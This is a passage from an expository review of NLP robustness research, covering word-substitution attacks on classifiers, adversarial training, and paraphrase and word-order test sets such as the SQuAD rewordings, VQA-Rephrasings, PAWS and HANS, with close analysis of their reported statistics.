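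These totals depend on an automatic similarity measure called chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. To choose it, Michel and colleagues had people rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning in well-formed language). ChrF had the highest correlation with the human ratings, 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English. METEOR, which recognizes synonyms, reached 0.44 and 0.48, and BLEU, which counts exact word matches, reached 0.42 and 0.36. Even chrF therefore measures similarity of meaning only moderately well. It may also score misspelled sentences too highly, because misspellings leave most characters in place. The nearest-word attack preserved the Czech and German sources better than misspelling did when similarity was measured with METEOR.

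### Attacks that change the right answer

The most damaging objection to an attack on a sentiment classifier is that the rewrite changed the true sentiment, since the classifier's new answer is then correct. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, pointed out that attacks would be trivial if this were allowed, because a program could replace "amazing" with "awful". Less obvious swaps, such as "good" to "tolerable", can have the same effect.

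Xu and colleagues tested six attacks on smaller networks and compared them at matching levels of damage, so that an attack would not look cleaner just because it was weaker. Crowdworkers then judged the sentiment of altered reviews from the best three attacks without seeing the originals. Xu and colleagues concluded that all the methods sacrifice the original sentiment to some extent and in a way "cheat" by reversing it. The problem was clearest in short Yelp reviews with an obvious opinion.

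TextFooler was among the better methods in this study, and on those short reviews it was the only one that produced good paraphrases. The test was much gentler than the one behind the low ratings that Morris and colleagues obtained, so the two results don't conflict. TextFooler could change at most seven words, and even at the stronger setting the classifiers still labeled about 70% of Yelp reviews correctly, whereas Jin and colleagues had reduced BERT's accuracy to 6.6%. The evidence for a trade-off is mixed. For TextFooler and one other method, HotFlip, workers agreed with the original sentiment more often at the stronger setting, though with 50 examples per setting, that could be chance.

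### Training on the altered texts

If the altered texts reveal real weaknesses, training a model on them with their original labels should make it harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered texts to the LSTM's training data. The retrained model classified nearly all of them correctly but was no harder to attack with new ones. Jin and colleagues reported a modest gain, with BERT's accuracy under attack rising after retraining from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

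Morris and colleagues could not reproduce the robustness gain that Jin and colleagues had reported from adversarial training. From 9,595 training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. The team added each set to the original data and trained five models per set, starting from different random values. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences, while TFAdjusted's smaller, cleaner set slightly raised it. Results varied so much between training runs that the earlier gain may have been due to chance if Jin and colleagues trained only one model per dataset.

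In translation, the quality of the altered training examples made a clearer difference. Michel and colleagues trained the French system entirely on altered sentences. Training on unrestricted word swaps lowered its chrF score on ordinary sentences from 55.7 to 53.4, probably because the reference translations no longer matched the altered French. Training on misspellings barely changed the score, at 55.6, and reduced the output loss under misspelling attacks from 23.6% to 15.7%. This doesn't show that the system would be more robust to synonym substitution, because the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

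### How much survived

Hauser and colleagues gave the lowest estimate of how often attacks preserve meaning. They asked workers to rate on a seven-point scale whether single swaps preserved meaning, and counted a swap as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree"). When the words were shown in context, 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid. If an attack needs i swaps and each is independently valid with probability q, all of them are valid with probability qⁱ. For q = 0.24, this gives 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of swaps in each attack, the team estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT were valid. Its estimates for the four attack methods it studied ranged from 1% to 4%.

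As with SCPN, this figure is not the share of texts open to a valid attack, because TextFooler stops at its first success and may miss a valid one. The standard is also stricter than sentiment classification needs. In both early studies, people gave about 92% of the altered texts their original label, and a classifier that changes its answer on those texts is wrong even if some of the meaning has shifted. The low ratings in 2020 show that the attacks were poor tests of strict semantic invariance, but not that most of the classifiers' new answers were right.

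TFAdjusted's 5% to 15% is a better estimate of what remains, although it could be too high or too low. Hauser and colleagues note that its thresholds discard many swaps that people accept, but Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that many bad swaps pass. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in news texts and looked up the 30 nearest neighbors of each in the counter-fitted vectors. According to a standard dictionary database, an average of 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense the text required, about one was a synonym in some other sense (like "urge" for "recommend" in a film review), and 1.55 were different forms of the same word. The dictionary is a strict standard, and nobody asked people to judge the remaining 27.

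Raising the word-similarity threshold favors different forms of the same word, because their vectors are closer than those of true synonyms. These swaps are mostly ungrammatical, and the grammar checker, LanguageTool, misses many of them. When Chiang and Lee introduced errors into an average of 4.37 verbs in each of 1,039 correct texts, LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per text. Sentence encoders also failed to catch opposites. Their similarity scores fell about as much when words were replaced with antonyms as when they were replaced with synonyms.

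Some of TFAdjusted's successful attacks nevertheless expose clear mistakes by BERT. One review advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" makes the wording slightly odd but the review no more favorable, yet BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. BERT made the same mistake on a review that finds a film only partly satisfying, when "clever bits" became "clever traits".

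The low success rate doesn't prove that BERT is robust to paraphrase, either, because the strict limits left TextFooler few substitutes to try. Its search made an average of only 27 queries per text. Morris and colleagues concluded that BERT was relatively robust to the synonym attacks of the time, but left open how it would do against freer paraphrases that really kept the meaning.

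## 2019: Reworded questions about texts and images

By 2019 a program could mislead most language models by trying one rewording after another until a prediction changed. The success rate of such an attack depends on how long it searches and how freely it may rewrite, so it is a poor guide to how often a model fails on ordinary phrasing. Two collections of reworded questions from 2019 are better evidence, because people wrote or checked the rewordings and nobody used the models under test to choose them. Gan and Ng reworded questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) collected rewordings of questions about photographs.

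### Why the model should not choose its own test

An attack that consults a model selects the inputs on which that model does worst. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) gives a rough measure of this effect. It reuses Jia and Liang's added sentences, which AddSent picks separately for each model. BERT-Large, the larger of BERT's two standard versions, had 82.5% accuracy on the unaltered passages. Its accuracy fell to 55.9% with the sentences picked to mislead it, 60.9% with those picked to mislead RoBERTa-Large, and 64.6% with one approved sentence picked at random. Selecting sentences by consulting the model therefore accounted for about a third of the 26.6-point loss.

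*Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that ordinary paraphrases of the text in SQuAD passages raised errors only a little. Paraphrases generated to leave out the words that most affected the model's prediction lowered F1 from 89.96 to 84.55 on 1,000 questions.

A test set fixed in advance also gives every model the same questions. But rewordings made without consulting the model can still be incorrect. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) used SCPN to paraphrase the passages in RACE, a collection of multiple-choice reading tests. SCPN was given each sentence's own top-level structure as the template, because other templates produced more invalid text. Four pretrained models still lost between 9 and 12 points of accuracy. People who read 50 of the altered items found 15 unanswerable.

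Those broken items could explain the whole loss. RACE questions have four options. If ALBERT, the best of the four models, had kept its 86.0% accuracy on the 70% of items that were sound and answered the rest at random, it would have scored about 68%. It actually scored 73.7%. The team left the paraphrases out of its benchmark.

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* notes that paraphrase generators also favor common word sequences, whereas a model should be consistent however unusual the phrasing is. Gan and Ng used a generator and had people check its paraphrases. Shah and colleagues had people write the paraphrases as well as check them.

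### A paraphraser that takes suggestions

Gan and Ng wanted several rewordings of each question, so they trained their network to include a suggested word or phrase in its output. One training pair is "what nutrients do green peppers have in them?" and "what nutrients does a green pepper contain?" The word "contain" appears only in the second question, so it can serve as the suggestion. The network learns to produce the second question when given the first question and "contain".

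A program looked up the words and phrases of each SQuAD question in a public database of paraphrases and gave the matches to the network as suggestions for rewording. It kept only outputs that scored above 0.95 on an automatic similarity scale. In one question, the European Court of Justice cannot uphold measures that are "incompatible with" something, and the task is to name it. The network produced versions with "inconsistent with" and "not compatible with". It also changed "cannot uphold" to "has not been able to uphold", which describes past events instead of stating a legal rule.

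Two crowdworkers rated each of 3,000 rewordings, with instructions that the original and reworded questions should have the same answer. The 78.1% validity rate comes from these ratings. The workers also rated 78.6% of the rewordings as fluent English. Gan and Ng kept a rewording only if both workers accepted its meaning, and kept at most one for each original question, which left 1,062. The finished set is therefore cleaner than the 3,000 that were rated. They did not require fluency, so some of the questions may be awkward.

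The three models were BERT, BiDAF and the passage-reading part of DrQA, an older system built on LSTMs. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer.

| Model | F1, original | F1, reworded | Exact match, original | Exact match, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 83.62% | 79.85% |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 67.33% | 65.25% |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 67.80% | 63.84% |

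In one failure, the question "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?" got the correct answer "flattened". When "happening to" became "going on with", the answer changed to "growth".

BERT matched the reference on 888 of the original questions and 848 of the reworded ones, a net loss of 40. BiDAF's net loss was 42 and DrQA's was 22. BERT was much more accurate than BiDAF, but its net loss was almost as large.

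Gan and Ng call the drops significant but report no statistical test. Chance could explain BERT's loss only if more than about 400 questions switched between right and wrong in either direction, which is unlikely. Chance could more easily explain DrQA's net loss of 22 questions, because about 126 such switches, or 12% of the set, would be enough.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2020) later found a similar result with BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, in *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*. Its F1 was 85.7 on the reworded questions and 87.9 on the full SQuAD development set, the source of the originals. The comparison is fair because Gan and Ng's BERT scored about the same on the full set (91.00) as on the originals they had reworded (90.78).

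These drops of two or three points apply to small changes in wording, because the 0.95 threshold removed paraphrases that changed the wording more, along with wrong ones. The threshold probably also made changes in sentence structure rare. Alting von Geusau and Bloem later built a set of SQuAD question pairs that differ in this way, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Question-Answering Models to Paraphrased Questions*.

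### The year next to the wrong words

Gan and Ng wrote another 56 rewordings by hand to exploit a known shortcut in models trained on SQuAD. These models tend to match strings, picking an answer of the right type, such as a year or a name, from a part of the passage that shares many words with the question.

According to one passage, *Doctor Who* episodes "have been televised since 1963", and a 2009 special was the first to be filmed for high-definition television (HDTV). Asked "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", a model correctly answered "2009". Gan and Ng changed the question to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" The correct answer was still "2009", but the new question shared the words "since", "been" and "televised" with the passage's statement about 1963, and the model answered "1963".

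Jia and Liang had exploited the same shortcut by adding a sentence to the passage, but here the passage is unchanged and the question is one that a person might well ask.

| Model | Exact matches, original | Exact matches, reworded | F1, original | F1, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46 of 56 | 32 of 56 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 40 of 56 | 22 of 56 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 42 of 56 | 17 of 56 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

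Rewording almost certainly lowers accuracy, but the size of the drop is uncertain. With only 56 questions, each answer changes the score by 1.8 percentage points. BERT's 32 correct answers are consistent with a true rate of about 44% to 69%. Its 25-point drop could reflect a true drop of about 16 to 38 points, assuming that rewording never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Shinoda and colleagues' results show how unstable a test of only 56 questions is. They trained five versions of BERT-base, one on SQuAD alone and four with different sets of extra machine-generated questions. F1 varied only between 85.2 and 86.7 on the 1,062 ordinary rewordings, but between 50.2 and 59.0 on the 56 questions. Some of the extra training may have helped, but averaging three models that differed only in their random starting values also raised the score on the 56 questions from 50.2 to 53.2.

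The 56 questions also can't show how common the problem is. Gan and Ng searched the development set for passages where a tempting wrong answer appeared near words they could use to reword the question, and they don't report how many questions they read. They didn't consult a model, but they chose the wordings to cause errors, so the result is closer to an attack than to a sample of what users type.

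The shortcut may still cause errors more often for ordinary users than it does on SQuAD's own test questions. The people who wrote those questions had the passage in front of them and could borrow words from around the right answer. Someone who hasn't seen the passage can't do this, and may happen to use words that occur near a wrong answer.

Retraining on generated paraphrases recovered part of the loss on both sets.

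Small changes in wording can hurt performance more when the question states the task itself. The decaNLP benchmark presents ten language tasks as question answering. A sentiment item, for example, comes with a question about whether the text is positive or negative. *Ask me in your own words* introduces crowdworkers' paraphrases of these questions. Models did much worse on some of them, including those that swapped the order of the labels. A likely reason is that a model trained with one fixed question per task doesn't need to process the question's wording closely.

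### Three rewordings for each photograph

Shah and colleagues built the VQA-Rephrasings dataset from VQA v2.0, a standard set of questions about photographs. They picked one question at random for each of the 40,504 images in the VQA v2.0 validation set and asked people to write three rewordings of each. Including the originals, the dataset has 162,016 questions.

The writers saw the original question and its correct answer, and had to keep the answer the same. Other people then compared each rewording with its original and rejected it if the two might have different answers or if the grammar was wrong. They rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings (1.1%), which went back for another attempt. In a trial with 50 questions, the team had found that writers did best when the instructions showed only examples of bad rewordings, with explanations.

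The rejection rate is far lower than for any of the automatic methods, although the judges were asked a different question. Questions in the collection average 7.15 words, compared with 6.32 in VQA v2.0, which suggests that people added words more often than they cut them when rewording.

### The consensus score

With four wordings of every question, Shah and colleagues could ask how often a model gets all of them right. They defined a consensus score, CS(k), which requires k correct answers at once. Take a question with n wordings, of which the model answers m correctly. List every possible set of k wordings, and count those in which all the answers are right:

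CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In VQA-Rephrasings n is 4, the original and its three rewordings.

Suppose a model answers three of the four wordings correctly. CS(1) is then 0.75. CS(2) is 0.5, because three of the six pairs exclude the wording that the model got wrong. Only one of the four sets of three excludes it, so CS(3) is 0.25. The single set of four includes it, so CS(4) is 0.

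| Wordings right | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model's score is the average over all the questions. CS(1) is a form of accuracy, and CS(4) is the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording.

The consensus score does not strictly measure semantic invariance. A model that gives the same wrong answer four times is perfectly invariant but scores 0. A model can also change its answer without lowering its score, because photographs often allow several answers and CS(k) accepts any that at least one human annotator gave. For the question "Where is the dog laying?", the accepted answers include "outside", "street", "sidewalk", "ground" and even "yes", so a model could give a different answer to each wording and still score 1.

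Scoring may also count some harmless differences as failures. *Contrast and Classify* (Kant, Moudgil and colleagues, 2020) shows a case in which a model's answer was plural for some wordings of a question and singular for another. If the annotators had used only the plural, the singular would count as a failure, although few users would mind.

### How four visual models did

Shah and colleagues tested four published models. Bottom-Up Top-Down (BUTD) had won the annual VQA competition in 2017, and a combination of Pythia models had won in 2018. The accuracy figures use the competition's scoring, which gives partial credit for answers that few annotators chose.

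| Model | Accuracy, full validation set | Accuracy, rewordings | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 61.04% | 46.87% | 32.76% |
| BUTD | 65.05% | 51.22% | 34.47% |
| Pythia | 65.78% | 54.20% | 39.49% |
| BAN | 66.04% | 55.87% | 39.87% |

The original questions are a sample of the validation set, so the first column roughly shows the models' accuracy on them. MUTAN's exact accuracy on the originals was 59.08%, two points below its accuracy on the full set. Rewording therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 10 points or more, and no model got even 40% of the questions right in all four wordings.

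Pythia's attention weights show how much each region of the picture contributes to its answer. In selected examples, some rewordings also shifted these weights away from the relevant region, and Pythia then answered incorrectly.

The published consensus scores contain a small inconsistency. By definition, CS(2) can't be lower than 2 × CS(3) − CS(4), and every row of the worked table fits this rule. MUTAN's scores for k = 1 to 4 are 56.68, 43.63, 38.94 and 32.76, so its CS(2) should be at least 45.12, about 1.5 points above the published score. At least one of these figures is wrong or comes from a slightly different calculation, so a gap as small as the one between Pythia and BAN means little.

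A model can also get a low consensus score either because it is sensitive to wording or because it cannot answer the questions. The full set of scores helps separate these failures. Kant and colleagues report CS(1) to CS(4) scores of 67.58, 60.04, 55.53 and 52.36 for a later model, a transformer (the type of network that BERT also uses) trained partly on back-translated questions. CS(4) is the share of questions with all four wordings right. CS(3) exceeds it by a quarter of the share with exactly three right, so that share is 4 × (55.53 − 52.36), or 12.7%. Similar calculations give the shares with two, one and none right.

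| Wordings right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 12.7% |
| 2 | 8.0% |
| 1 | 6.8% |
| 0 | 20.2% |

The model answered 27.5% of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. It got another 20.2% wrong in every wording. CS(4) counts these as failures too, but wording alone doesn't explain them. The errors cluster heavily on particular questions. If the model had an independent 67.58% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would get all four right only 21% of the time.

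Shah and colleagues designed the collection partly to test cycle-consistent training, a remedy in which a model also generates questions from answers. They report no human score, so it is unclear how close to 100% a perfect reader would score.

### Visual questions whose answers should change

All of these tests could favor a model that ignores much of the question. Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, addressed this with ConVQA, which groups questions about the same visual fact even if their correct answers differ. In one example, a baseline model, also of the BUTD type, answered that the mountains in a picture were large. It also answered "yes" both when asked whether they were large and when asked whether they were small.

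ConVQA has a logic-based part and a commonsense part. A program wrote the logic-based questions from templates, using existing annotations of what each image contains, and workers cleaned a test set of 12,325 of them. For the commonsense part, workers wrote related questions and had to avoid simple paraphrases. For instance, if a pizza is vegetarian, the answer to whether it has pepperoni should be no.

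Perfect consistency is the share of groups in which every answer is correct. The baseline had 70.34% accuracy and 36.25% perfect consistency on the logic-based questions, and 60.03% and 26.13% on the commonsense questions. With about 3.5 commonsense questions per image, independent errors at 60.03% accuracy would leave roughly 17% of groups fully correct, so getting one question right was only a modest sign that the model would get the related ones right.

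*CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) measures the two errors separately. Its six tests use paired items, mostly pairs of questions generated from nearly 200 templates. The answer should stay the same within a pair in four of the tests and change in the other two. Templates make the correct answers fairly reliable, but the rewordings are less varied than ones people write. A typical pair consists of "What color is the bottle on the shelf, white or blue?" and a question about whether the bottle's color seems "more white or blue".

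Jimenez and colleagues measured self-consistency, which on the rewording test is the share of pairs that get the same answer, right or wrong. The flip rate is the share of all pairs that get different answers. It was 3.4% for people and between 13.6% and 31.1% for the six models. Changing only the order of the items, as in "a van or a truck" and "a truck or a van", had a larger effect on the models, with flip rates of 29.0% to 41.4%, compared with 1.2% for people.

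ViLBERT was the most consistent model under rewording, with a self-consistency of 86.4%. But when a question such as "Are there any apples in this picture?" was changed to ask whether there were "no apples", ViLBERT changed its answer for only 18.7% of the pairs, and no other model exceeded 28.1%. People changed their answers for 88.5% of the pairs. Some of the consistency under rewording may therefore come from giving little weight to the small words that the templates vary.

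LXMERT, the most accurate model overall, gave matching answers to 83.8% of the reworded pairs but answered both questions correctly in only 61.9%. Its answers matched but were wrong in the other 21.9%.

### Comparing the two kinds of question

Rewording questions seems to do little harm to models that answer questions about text and a great deal to models that answer questions about images. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Gan and Ng compared average scores using one rewording per question, while CS(4) requires correct answers to four wordings of the same question. Given Gan and Ng's averages, BERT could have answered both wordings correctly for anywhere from 63.47% to 79.85% of the questions.

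Average accuracy is the relevant figure for a blind user who asks an app one question about a photograph. CS(4) is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many questions the app answers correctly in all four wordings.

Scoring doesn't account for the whole difference, because the average losses also differ. Models lost 2 to 4 points of exact match on ordinary rewordings of SQuAD questions, and roughly 10 or more points of accuracy on the visual ones. The main reason may be how the teams produced the rewordings. Gan and Ng's generator made small edits, and their filter removed anything that differed greatly from the original, while Shah and colleagues' writers could rephrase the question as they liked. But the tasks, models and rules for partial credit also differed, and neither team tried both kinds of rewording on the same questions.

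## 2019: Sentence pairs with the same words and different meanings

A model that ignores part of its input can pass a rewording test, so researchers also needed tests in which the meaning changes but the words hardly do. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the largest one for paraphrase identification, *PAWS*. *PAWS* starts with the phrase "flights from New York to Florida". "Flights to Florida from NYC" means the same, while "Flights from Florida to New York" uses exactly the same words as the original but describes the opposite trip. A program that only compares lists of words will classify the original and the reversed phrase as paraphrases.

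A paraphrase identification model estimates SemEq, the function in the definition of semantic invariance. A reliable model could replace the human judges who check rewrites. But a model that relies on lexical overlap, the degree to which two sentences share words regardless of order, would classify the reversed flight as a valid rewrite.

### Why word matching works on Quora

Quora Question Pairs has about 400,000 pairs. Most of its non-paraphrases are related questions, which seldom use exactly the same words. Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 pairs with identical words, and 20% of those were non-paraphrases. A model that labels every such pair a paraphrase is right 80% of the time. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 247 of these non-paraphrases in the training data, fewer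 than one pair in a thousand.

Word overlap also helps predict whether two questions are paraphrases when their words are not identical. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, divided the number of distinct words that two questions share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.51 for paraphrases and 0.34 for non-paraphrases. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, trained a small classifier on overlap features alone, and it labeled almost 80% of the Quora training pairs correctly. Labeling every pair a non-paraphrase would be correct for only about 63%, since about 150,000 of the 400,000 pairs are paraphrases.

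### Swapping words and translating through German

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) takes its source sentences from Quora and Wikipedia. A program makes most of the non-paraphrases by swapping words within a sentence.

1. It tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organizations. The flight phrase becomes a template with two slots for places.
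2. It fills the slots from left to right with words from the original sentence that have the right tag, using each word once. Either "New York" or "Florida" can go in the first place slot.
3. A language model trained on a billion words scores the partial sentences, and the program keeps the best 100 at each step.
4. The program accepts the best new sentence s′ if LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3, where LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to a sentence. With natural logarithms, s′ can be up to about 20 times less probable than the original s.

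About 3% of the candidates got through. Zhang and colleagues also removed nearly all the swaps that just reordered a list, such as "A and B" to "B and A". That left 16,280 pairs from Quora and 50,000 from Wikipedia.

Annotators read each new sentence without seeing its source, and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They kept about 88% of the Quora sentences and 95% of the Wikipedia sentences. Five raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. By majority vote, 67% of the word-swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the word-swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases.

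Zhang and colleagues wanted a more even mix of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so they used back-translation to produce paraphrases. They chose German because it led to more word reordering than other languages. The system translated each sentence into German five ways, then translated each German version back into English five ways, giving up to 25 candidates. The team kept candidates whose word counts were close to the original's, and sampled them so that at least half had an inversion rate above 0.02.

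The inversion rate measures how far the word order has changed. A program links each word in one sentence to the same word in the other, then calculates the fraction of link pairs that cross. In the paper's example, six links form 15 pairs, of which 9 cross, so the rate is 9/15 = 0.6.

A high inversion rate doesn't mean that the meaning has changed. If "New York" counts as one word, "flights from New York to Florida" again has five links, which form ten pairs. Four pairs cross when it is matched with its paraphrase, "flights to Florida from New York", so the inversion rate is 0.4. Three cross when it is matched with "flights from Florida to New York", which has a different meaning, so the rate is only 0.3.

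Raters accepted 94.9% of the 26,897 back-translated Wikipedia pairs as paraphrases. The translation systems did poorly on Quora questions, so the Quora part contains only pairs made by swapping words.

To balance the labels further, the team combined the two kinds of rewrite. Suppose s₂ is a swapped version of s₁, and s₁′ is a back-translation of s₁. If raters judged that s₁′ was a paraphrase of s₁ but s₂ was not, then s₂ and s₁′ must differ in meaning, so they form a new non-paraphrase pair. If both rewrites are paraphrases of s₁, they are paraphrases of each other. If neither is, the label is unknown, so the team left the pair out.

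| Part of PAWS | Pairs | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 12,665 | 31.3% |
| Wikipedia | 65,401 | 44.2% |
| Extra Wikipedia swaps, for training only | 30,397 | 9.6% |
| Total | 108,463 | |

### Comparing the scores with constant answers

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on Quora, then again on Quora plus 11,988 of the Quora-based PAWS pairs. The simplest, the bag-of-words model, turns each sentence into a vector based on its single words and adjacent word pairs. It classifies a pair as a paraphrase if the cosine similarity of the vectors exceeds 0.5. BiLSTM and ESIM process words in order, while DecAtt matches words between the sentences without using their order. DIIN compares short word sequences across the two sentences.

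| Model | Quora, trained on Quora | PAWS, trained on Quora | PAWS, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| DecAtt | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing what a constant answer would score. On the whole Quora part of PAWS, always answering "yes" would score 31.3% and always answering "no" would score 68.7%. But the PAWS scores in the table come from a held-out set of only 677 pairs, and the paper doesn't report the share of paraphrases in that set.

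Later results make it possible to calculate the share. Utama and colleagues' BERT, trained on Quora, correctly classified 96.9% of the paraphrases and 9.8% of the non-paraphrases. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues give its overall accuracy as 34.3%. If p is the share of paraphrases, then

96.9p + 9.8(1 − p) = 34.3,

so p is about 0.28. Scores for a different model in Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, give the same result. On this set, "always yes" therefore scores about 28% and "always no" about 72%.

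Before PAWS training, all six models scored much closer to a model that always answers "paraphrase" than to one that never does. When the two sentences had the same words, Utama and colleagues' BERT labeled 97% of the paraphrases as paraphrases, but also 90% of the non-paraphrases. On ordinary Quora questions, the same model correctly classified 88.4% of the paraphrases and 92.5% of the non-paraphrases, so it could reject pairs whose words differed.

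Training on PAWS hardly changed the bag-of-words model's answers. The model gives two sentences with the same words nearly the same vector, so their cosine similarity stays close to 1 and it still classifies them as paraphrases.

BiLSTM, ESIM and DecAtt gained between 23 and 34 points but still scored lower than a model that always answers "no". Much of their improvement could come from answering "no" more often. However, their area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) shows that they also learned to tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases to some extent. AUC measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases, regardless of the cutoff for answering "yes". After PAWS training, the three models had AUCs between 48% and 52%, compared with about 28% for random scores.

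DecAtt's knowledge can't be about word order, but the model may have learned which words tend to appear in pairs whose meaning changes. For example, swapping "good" and "bad" in "Can a bad person become good?" changes the meaning, but swapping "job" and "study" in a question about which to prefer does not.

BERT and DIIN were the only models that clearly beat giving the same answer to every pair. BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora questions remained 90.5%. DIIN came within about a point of BERT on PAWS without pretraining and with only 590,000 parameters, while BERT has more than 100 million. A small model can evidently learn from these pairs if it can represent word order and has enough examples.

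The models' scores differed more on the Wikipedia pairs. If the test pairs have the same mix as the Wikipedia part as a whole, answering "no" every time would score 55.8%. After training on Wikipedia pairs, the bag-of-words model also scored 55.8%, and DecAtt scored 57.1%. Giving DecAtt word representations that reflected the surrounding words raised its accuracy to 68.6%. DIIN reached 88.6% and BERT 90.4%.

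The models needed many examples. With 6,000 PAWS pairs added to the Quora training data, the AUCs of BERT and DIIN rose from about 30% to 74% and were still climbing. Utama and colleagues added only 2,500 pairs and tested BERT on about 10,000 others. It scored 71.6%, barely above the roughly 69% it would have got by always answering "no". Training on PAWS pairs from Quora improved DIIN's results on the Wikipedia pairs, but less than training on Wikipedia pairs did. Its AUC on the Wikipedia test was 46.0% after training on the Quora data alone, 70.5% with the Quora-based PAWS pairs added, and 92.9% with the Wikipedia pairs added instead.

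### How noisy the PAWS labels are

Jayawardena and Yapa (2024) report in *ParaFusion* that a considerable portion of PAWS is noisy, but that the labeled portion is of high quality. They don't give an error rate. The noisy portion is probably the additional set of 656,000 Wikipedia pairs that Zhang and colleagues labeled automatically, treating every swap as a non-paraphrase and every back-translation as a paraphrase. Judging by human ratings of similar pairs, about 12% of the swaps and 5% of the back-translations would get the wrong label. Initial training on this set still raised accuracy on the Wikipedia test from 67.2% to 81.9% for ESIM and from 90.4% to 91.9% for BERT.

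For the human-labeled pairs, Zhang and colleagues kept only those on which at least four of five raters agreed. For example, they dropped a pair of questions about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, identical except that the centuries were swapped, because the raters split three to two. Among the Quora pairs they kept, individual ratings matched the majority 95.8% of the time, so about one pair in five had a single dissenter. This filtering makes the test cleaner than an unfiltered sample but also easier, because the most debatable pairs are missing.

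When correcting swapped sentences, annotators sometimes restored the original, which produced pairs of identical sentences. The team removed these pairs from the test sets but kept them for training, where they make up about 8% of the data. Without them, a trained model would give identical sentences low similarity scores. Evidently, a model trained on PAWS can stop treating high word overlap as evidence that sentences mean the same thing and start treating it as evidence that they differ.

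### The same shortcut in entailment

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether entailment models rely on word overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. Their dataset, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three shortcuts.

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any sentence made from its words.
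- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This wrongly derives "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This wrongly derives "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

The training data favored these shortcuts. In MultiNLI, 2,158 training examples supported the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise had a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a separate rule about negation and still rely on overlap elsewhere.

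McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 examples from each of 30 templates, half of them entailments. They chose words that made sense in either role, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it described something absurd, such as a book reading a student.

Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, labeled nearly everything in HANS as entailment. BERT had about 84% accuracy on MultiNLI. On the HANS examples without entailment, its accuracy averaged about 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, compared with 50% for guessing. It misclassified every example that swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

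Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, with 76% accuracy, but unlike the models, they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the training data, because other work had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT did very well on new examples from those templates without losing accuracy on MultiNLI.

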